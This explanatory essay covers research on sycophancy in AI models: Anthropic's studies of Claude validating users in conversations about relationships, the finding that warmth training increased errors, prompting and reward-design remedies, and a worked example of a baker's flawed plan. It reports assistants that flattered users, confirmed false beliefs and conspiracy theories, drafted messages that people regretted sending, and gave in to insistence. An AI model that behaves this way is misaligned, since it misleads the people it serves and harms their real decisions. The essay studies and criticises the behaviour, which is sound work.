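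Anthropic thinks pushback from users helps explain why Claude is often sycophantic in conversations about relationships, but the figures suggest it explains little. If Claude had been sycophantic in 18 per cent of the relationship conversations with pushback and 9 per cent of the rest, its overall rate on relationships would have been about 11 per cent, but the actual rate was 25 per cent. Something else about these conversations must matter more. Anthropic also mentions another possible reason, which is that Claude hears only one side of the story.

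The comparison between 18 and 9 per cent is hard to interpret as well. If Claude agrees with a user from the start, she has no reason to push back, so conversations with and without pushback differ before anyone objects. Pushing back also doesn't mean that a user dislikes contradiction. The person with the text messages knew who had received them and what had happened before, so an objection might have given Claude a good reason to change its mind.

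Users did not push back in about four-fifths of the conversations about relationships. We can't tell how many of them accepted an unwelcome opinion and how many heard what they wanted to hear. It would be more useful to know what share of users object after Claude contradicts them, and how many of them carry on talking.

Anthropic used Claude to grade Claude's own replies, so all these rates may miss kinds of flattery that Claude fails to detect in its own writing. Staff checked only a small subset of the results by hand, using conversations that people had shared through the feedback buttons. The 38 per cent for spirituality is especially hard to interpret. If someone asks what a tarot card means for her marriage, a grader could see a reply within the terms of tarot either as helpful or as a failure to speak frankly. Anthropic also used the findings to train later models, and it acknowledges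 that Claude's users are not representative of the population.

### Ratings before and after regret

Unlike the guidance study, another Anthropic study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), reports what people thought of the advice. Mrinank Sharma also led the earlier research on whether raters reward agreement. *Who's in Charge?* looks for conversations that could leave people less in control of their own lives. It defines a person as *disempowered* in a situation if her beliefs about it are inaccurate, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions conflict with her values.

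A single conversation seldom shows whether any of this has happened. The researchers therefore mostly measured the potential for it, on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. Suppose a woman asks Claude whether her boyfriend's silence means that he is manipulating her:

- If Claude confirms it without knowing why he is silent, it could distort her beliefs.
- If it declares that she must put her own protection first, it could replace her judgement of what matters in the relationship.
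- If it writes the message that ends the relationship and she sends it unchanged, her action may not reflect what she wanted.

Claude Opus 4.5 graded 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, after a smaller model had filtered out irrelevant ones such as routine coding. Severe cases were rare. According to Anthropic's summary, about one conversation in 1,300 had the potential to severely distort the user's beliefs, one in 2,100 their value judgements, and one in 6,000 their actions. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle. More than 95 per cent of the model's grades were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels.

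Sycophantic validation was the most common way Claude risked distorting people's beliefs, and users usually sought it. They asked whether they were wrong, whether Claude agreed, or what to say next, and rarely objected to the answer.

To find out how people felt about such conversations, Sharma and colleagues analyzed a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The table compares the share of thumbs-up for such conversations with the average for all rated conversations.

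| What could be distorted | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | Above average | Below average |

The first column of results suggests that people liked these conversations at the time, but not necessarily because Claude agreed with them. A woman who asks for a message to her boyfriend may give the reply a thumbs-up only because it is what she asked for and is well written. If Claude had asked what she hoped the message would achieve, she might have been just as pleased, or annoyed at still having no message. The researchers found the same pattern across all topics, but they could not see how the same person would have rated a different reply.

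The second column covers people who seemed to have acted on what Claude told them. Some sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and came back upset. "I regretted it instantly", one wrote, and another said, "I should have listened to my own intuition". The results included blocked numbers, worse arguments and damaged relationships. These conversations received substantially fewer thumbs-up than average.

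This is rare evidence of considered preferences in real use, and it agrees with the shopping experiment in which buyers rated a chatbot lower once they learned that it had misled them. But part of the drop in ratings comes from the definition of distortion. The grader often relied on expressions of regret to recognise that someone's actions or value judgements had been distorted, and people who say they regret taking advice can be expected to rate it badly. The ratings show that regret goes with disapproval, but not how many people who act on such advice come to regret it.

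The cases were also few, with signs of distorted action in 0.018 per cent of the December conversations, or about one in 5,600. The team found no distorted value judgements in those conversations, so the low ratings for such judgements must come from the older, rated ones. Both figures are probably too low, since someone whose relationship has just ended may not want to go back and tell Claude about it.

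People who had adopted false beliefs behaved differently. Some apparently acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had confirmed, by sending confrontational messages, ending relationships or preparing public announcements. Some lost money or faced legal trouble. Most still believed the theory and continued to rate the conversations above average. Bad consequences changed people's opinion of the advice only if they connected the two. The students didn't make that connection, and blamed themselves when a chatbot's advice failed to fix their programs.

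The team also tested a preference model by having it choose the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies. This barely changed how common disempowering replies were. The preference model therefore didn't favour them as much as users' thumbs ratings would suggest, but it did little to discourage them.

### What real use adds to experiments

Records of real use can capture events that are too rare, too harmful or too slow to study in a laboratory. If users show regret at having acted on advice in one conversation in 5,600, an experiment with 1,000 participants who each have one conversation would probably contain no such case. Researchers also could not ethically encourage someone to end a relationship to see whether she regrets it. And an hour-long session could not have produced the anger of people who lost an assistant they had used for more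 than a year.

But records can't show what the same people would have done with a different assistant. The woman who gave a thumbs-up to Claude's view of her boyfriend might also have given one to a careful disagreement. Researchers can test this in experiments by assigning people to assistants at random. They can also question every participant, whereas thumbs ratings come only from people who choose to give them. Anthropic points out that people are more likely to do so when a conversation was unusually good or bad.

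Companies also decide which of their records to publish. Anthropic's researchers released their grading instructions, so others can apply the same standards to other conversations, but outsiders can't check the conversations Anthropic studied. OpenAI has said that users in its test liked the April update, but it hasn't published the figures. Neither company has reported how many people stopped using its assistant because it agreed with them too much or too little, which would be the most direct evidence of how disagreement affects whether people keep using an assistant.

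An A/B test could combine the advantages of both kinds of research, because it randomly assigns real users to different versions while they deal with their own problems. The April test measured the wrong things too soon. A company could instead contact people from both groups a few weeks later, ask what they had done with the advice and whether they were glad of it, and have independent reviewers check a sample of the assistant's replies. Anthropic has suggested following up with people who received guidance from Claude, though not yet as part of such a test. Following up would identify people who regretted a message but never went back to say so. The reviewers would have to catch cases where users still believed something false, because those users would probably call the advice excellent.

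## Design choices for an assistant that is honest and still liked

Much of the dislike of contradiction seems to come from cold delivery, so one remedy is to make the assistant warmer while still having it contradict users. However, in a study published in *Nature* in April 2026, models trained to sound friendlier made more mistakes and agreed more often with users' false beliefs.

### Training a model to sound warmer

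In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that users had made public. They told GPT-4o to rewrite all 3,667 replies in a warmer style without changing the meaning or the facts. They then trained GPT-4o and four open models of various sizes from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba on the rewritten replies. Human raters confirmed that the trained models sounded warmer.

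The original and warm versions then answered 1,625 questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories. The original models were wrong between 4 and 35 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the subject. The table shows how much higher the warm models' error rates were, on average.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors (percentage points) |
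|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| The question and an emotion | 8.9 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The abstract reports an increase of 10 to 30 points, but these averages are all below that range or near the bottom of it. They still matter, because the warm models did worst when the user was sad or mistaken, which is when a wrong answer could do the most harm. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study (2026), which has the same title, gives the example of someone asking whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call this a hoax, but a warm one might begin by calling coughing "an interesting response".

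Ibrahim and colleagues checked in several ways whether warmth caused the increase in errors. Four of the five warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so the training had not made them generally less capable. Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average increase in errors from 7.4 to 7.0 points. The most informative check was to train three models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Their error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher, so retraining on this material did not by itself do much damage.

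Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that nobody had trained a model on the original replies, with their tone unchanged, for comparison. They did this with three small models and 15,870 conversations from the same collection. Both studies used the same question sets on knowledge, misconceptions and medicine. Averaged over the question sets and models, accuracy fell by 6.3 points after training on the original replies and by 5.9 points after training on warm ones, so warmth did not add to the loss.

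Both results may be right. All of Shi and colleagues' models had about 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), while the cold-style check used only larger models. Small models seem easier to damage, since the smallest one in the *Nature* study was the only one whose score fell on a standard test, by 8.6 points. Also, the original replies came from an early ChatGPT, so training on them could have taught newer models its mistakes. To settle the matter, researchers would have to train the larger models on original, cold and warm versions of the same replies.

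Shi and colleagues also trained models to match their tone to the task: direct about mathematics, firm with mistaken users, professional about medicine and warm with people in distress. On a test of whether a model goes along with the user's opinion, this raised the Llama model's share of independent answers from 3.7 to 9.6 per cent. The model still went along with the user nine times in ten, and it became worse at writing code.

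Neither study asked users how much they liked the warmer models. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* suggests that their opinion depends on the kind of warmth, since people thought well of assistants that sounded excited but not of obsequious ones. It also warns that adding empathy won't solve the problem if the qualities that make an assistant seem understanding also make it sycophantic.

Developers therefore have reason to want a warm assistant, but they should recheck its accuracy after each change of tone. The tests should include messages from users who are upset or wrong, because standard tests missed most of the damage in the *Nature* study.

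### Instructions added to each conversation

A developer can also add hidden instructions without changing the model. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) found that an indirect instruction worked better than telling a model not to be sycophantic.

The team at the UK's AI Security Institute began with 40 debatable yes/no questions, such as whether couples who share a mother tongue have stronger bonds. They turned each question into ten statements, varying how certain the speaker was and whose opinion it was. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every version ten times. Two models then graded the replies from 0 to 15 for flattery, excessive agreement and similar faults.

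Replies to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy, while replies to statements scored noticeably higher. Statements beginning with "I am convinced that" drew more sycophancy than those beginning with "I believe that", which drew more than plain statements. Part of the gap between questions and statements may come from the grading, because a question contains no opinion for the model to agree with.

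Dubois and colleagues then tried turning statements into questions automatically. If a baker writes, "I'm convinced my shop will pay for itself within six months," the model in the one-step method restates this as "Will the shop pay for itself within six months?" and answers that. In the two-step method, one model rewrites the message as a question and a second model sees only that question. The last column of the table shows the published estimates as odds of a higher sycophancy score, relative to a model that only repeated the user's statement before answering.

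| Instruction | Estimate | Odds of a higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the statement, then answer | 1.13 | 1 |
| Answer "without being sycophantic" | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Turn it into a question, then answer (one step) | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| A second model answers only the question (two steps) | −0.55 | 0.19 |

The method is simple, and users can apply it themselves by asking a question instead of stating a view. But the two-step version works by hiding parts of the user's message from the model that answers, including details it may need. If the baker had added that she was afraid of losing her savings, a bare question about the shop would leave that out. Dubois and colleagues warn that rewriting can change what the user meant and make replies less empathetic. They did not ask users to rate the replies, and because the questions had no clear answers, the experiment can't show whether the replies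 became more accurate.

In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) measured this loss of empathy. They tested eight current models in 500 conversations, each with a simulated user who kept pressing for agreement or needed some acknowledgement. Another model judged whether the assistant gave in or flattered the user, and whether it ignored or misrepresented what the user had said about their feelings and circumstances. The table below shows two of the models under three kinds of instruction, with the second fault labelled "cold".

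| Per cent of conversations | Standard | Accuracy first | Accuracy and warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophantic | 64.4 | 7.4 | 24.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, cold | 5.5 | 41.8 | Below 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, sycophantic | 27.4 | 3.1 | 8.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, cold | 0.9 | 15.5 | Below 2 |

Telling the models to put accuracy first made all eight less sycophantic and colder, although the increase in coldness was statistically clear for only five. This may help explain why participants in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* gave low ratings to an assistant with similar instructions. Asking for both accuracy and warmth cut sycophancy by more than half in Gemini and Astra without making them colder.

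Pulipaka and colleagues adjusted that last instruction until it did well on their own test, so it may do less well elsewhere. The judge was a model, though it agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. No one yet knows whether real users would prefer the balanced replies.

### Letting users choose the style

ChatGPT lets users pick a personality from a menu, and several assistants accept custom instructions that apply to every conversation. These options accommodate different tastes, and a user who asks for blunt criticism is less likely to feel that the assistant has taken over. *Antagonistic AI* (Cai, Arawjo and Glassman, 2024), an early proposal of this kind, argued that assistants that confront, interrupt or disagree with people could be useful if the user consents and the setting is suitable.

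If users can choose an assistant's style, many will choose agreement, as 54.6 per cent did when they tried three styles. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* concludes from this that giving users more control isn't enough, and that developers also need to make the models less sycophantic.

A developer could let users set how warm the assistant is and how often it volunteers criticism, but not whether it confirms a false claim. If a baker picks an "encouraging" setting, she has chosen how the assistant talks to her, but she probably hasn't asked it to misread her accounts. She could also tell it that she knows the risks and only wants encouragement today, and it could encourage her without saying anything untrue.

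In practice, warmth and accuracy are hard to adjust separately. Ibrahim and colleagues found that telling models to be warm reduced accuracy less, and less consistently, than retraining them to be warm, but one model still lost up to 14 points when users stated a false belief. A friendly setting could therefore make an assistant less accurate without the user knowing. Conversely, Pulipaka and colleagues found that an accuracy instruction of only three sentences made three out of four models colder, and two of the four were still colder when the instruction explicitly allowed warmth. A user who writes "just be accurate" may get a less considerate assistant than she wanted.

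Settings also don't help people who never open the menu, so the developer still has to choose a good default. And it isn't clear that people welcome contradiction more when they have chosen it. Researchers could test this by giving a critical assistant to people who asked for one, and telling some that they got it because they asked and others that it was assigned at random.

### What developers reward in training

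Developers collect most of their ratings right after a reply, when the user often can't tell whether the reply was correct. The simplest alternative is to show raters the correct answer before they rate. This would help if raters reward agreement because they mistake it for accuracy, but it only works where someone can establish the correct answer.

For advice, developers could ask people later how things turned out. In Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, only the chatbot trained with simulated outcomes kept its ratings once buyers learned the truth. Simulating the outcome avoids the wait but makes the ratings depend on how accurate the simulation is. Real delayed ratings have gaps too, because many people won't answer and some, like the Claude users who acted on false theories, won't have discovered their mistake.

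Experts could judge the replies instead. They would catch errors that users miss, but they are expensive and don't always agree. When Ye and colleagues asked researchers which behaviours were sycophantic, the reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.18. Averaging the ratings of ten experts would raise it to about 0.69, according to the standard formula. Experts would probably agree more about whether a tax calculation is right than about what counts as flattery, so a developer might need large panels only for personal advice.

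Developers can collect accuracy and satisfaction as separate scores, whoever does the rating. But if they add the two together, a high satisfaction score can make up for a low accuracy score. For example, on a scale from 0 to 1, a flattering reply might score 0.9 for satisfaction and 0.4 for accuracy, and an honest one 0.7 and 0.9. If satisfaction counts for 80 per cent of the total, the flattering reply wins by 0.80 to 0.74. A developer could avoid this by setting a minimum accuracy score, such as 0.8, and using satisfaction only to choose among the replies that meet it. This would exclude the flattering reply, however much people liked it. But the method depends on a reliable accuracy score, and there may not be one for replies about a quarrel between sisters.

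Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, though they say it is not yet known whether either would work. Rewarding warmth without accuracy looks like a mistake. When Shi and colleagues trained one small model mainly for empathy in a preliminary test, it became more empathetic but less honest and worse at recalling facts.

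Pulipaka and colleagues advise developers against using an automated judge like the one in *FIGS* as the reward, because the model would learn to satisfy that judge's reading of the rules. They add that nobody has yet established a way to train sycophancy out of a model.

### Written rules

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, the companies' written rules for their models, both tell the assistant not to be sycophantic. The February 2025 version of the Model Spec says that the facts in an answer should not depend on the user's stated opinion, and that someone who asks for a critique should get constructive feedback, not just praise. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 goes further and rules out even polite white lies, such as claiming to love an unwanted present.

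OpenAI and Anthropic differ on how far a user can override honesty. In that version of the Model Spec, honesty towards the user was a default that the user could override with an explicit instruction. Anthropic's constitution treats honesty as close to an absolute rule, although users can still ask for role-play or a one-sided argument, which the constitution doesn't count as lying. If the baker told each assistant to call her plan flawless whatever it thought, OpenAI's rules gave its assistant more room to comply.

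Under both documents, the assistant should also leave people's decisions to them. The Model Spec emphasises raising a concern and then respecting the user's wishes. Anthropic's constitution puts more weight on long-term wellbeing and says Claude should encourage only the kinds of reliance a person would endorse on reflection. This standard is close to a considered preference but harder to apply, because the model has to predict what the user would think later.

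Rules are easy to write and let outsiders see what a company is aiming for, but they don't ensure that a model follows them. OpenAI already had its rule against sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update that it soon withdrew, but none of its release checks tested for the behaviour. A few months after Anthropic published its constitution, it found sycophancy in a quarter of Claude's conversations about relationships. A rule is more useful if the company tests whether the model follows it before each release and publishes how often the model breaks it.

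### Three replies to a flawed plan

The following example is illustrative. The baker has £30,000 and sells out at her market stall every Saturday. Fitting out a shop will cost £24,000, and she expects it to lose £2,000 a month for the first six months. She asks the assistant to tell her that this is a brilliant plan. On her own figures, she will have £6,000 left to cover losses of £12,000, so her money will run out after three months. The assistant could reply in any of these ways:

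- *Agreeing:* "What a brilliant plan! You clearly have the talent and the courage for this. Go for it."
- *Blunt:* "This doesn't work. You'll be out of money in three months."
- *Warm but clear:* "Selling out every Saturday is a good sign that people want your bread. But on these figures your money runs out after three months, and you need it to last six. You're £6,000 short. A cheaper oven or a later opening might close the gap, and I can help you work out either."

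She would probably rate the agreeing reply highly right away, since it is what she asked for. She might not rate it above milder encouragement, because making a default assistant more flattering has not raised its ratings. Her rating should fall when the money runs out if she connects that to the reply, but she might blame the location or herself instead.

The blunt reply is correct but would probably get the lowest rating. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people rated replies ranging from critical to extremely flattering and found the critical ones least warm. The blunt reply might still change her mind. In Hruschka and Appel's political conversations, the brusque chatbot shifted opinions about as much as the one that listened, but people were much less willing to talk to it again.

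The third reply should come close to the first in immediate ratings. In the vignettes about quarrels, validation raised people's intention to return by only about a quarter of a point when both replies were warm. In the five-level comparison, stronger validation did not generally make replies seem warmer, though extreme flattery did in relationship conflicts. After three months in the shop, the third reply should be well ahead. These predictions come from different experiments, and nobody has tested the three kinds of reply together on a plan like this one.

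The reply compliments something that has actually happened, so the compliment is less likely to sound like an attempt to please her. It also states the shortfall early and gives a figure. If it had opened with "this looks great" and mentioned the money among some notes on opening hours, she could have thought the assistant approved. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, the version told to lead with agreement and raise concerns gently was well liked, but it abandoned correct answers under pressure more often than the default.

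If she then says that her parents will lend her the missing £6,000, the assistant should drop its objection, as all eight models in *FIGS* always did when given new information like this. If she only says that she is sure it will work out, the assistant should keep its answer, because the figures haven't changed. The models failed most often here, giving in to insistence in about a third of the conversations that tested for sycophancy. The assistant can keep to its figures and still help her write to the landlord, because the shop and the savings are hers.
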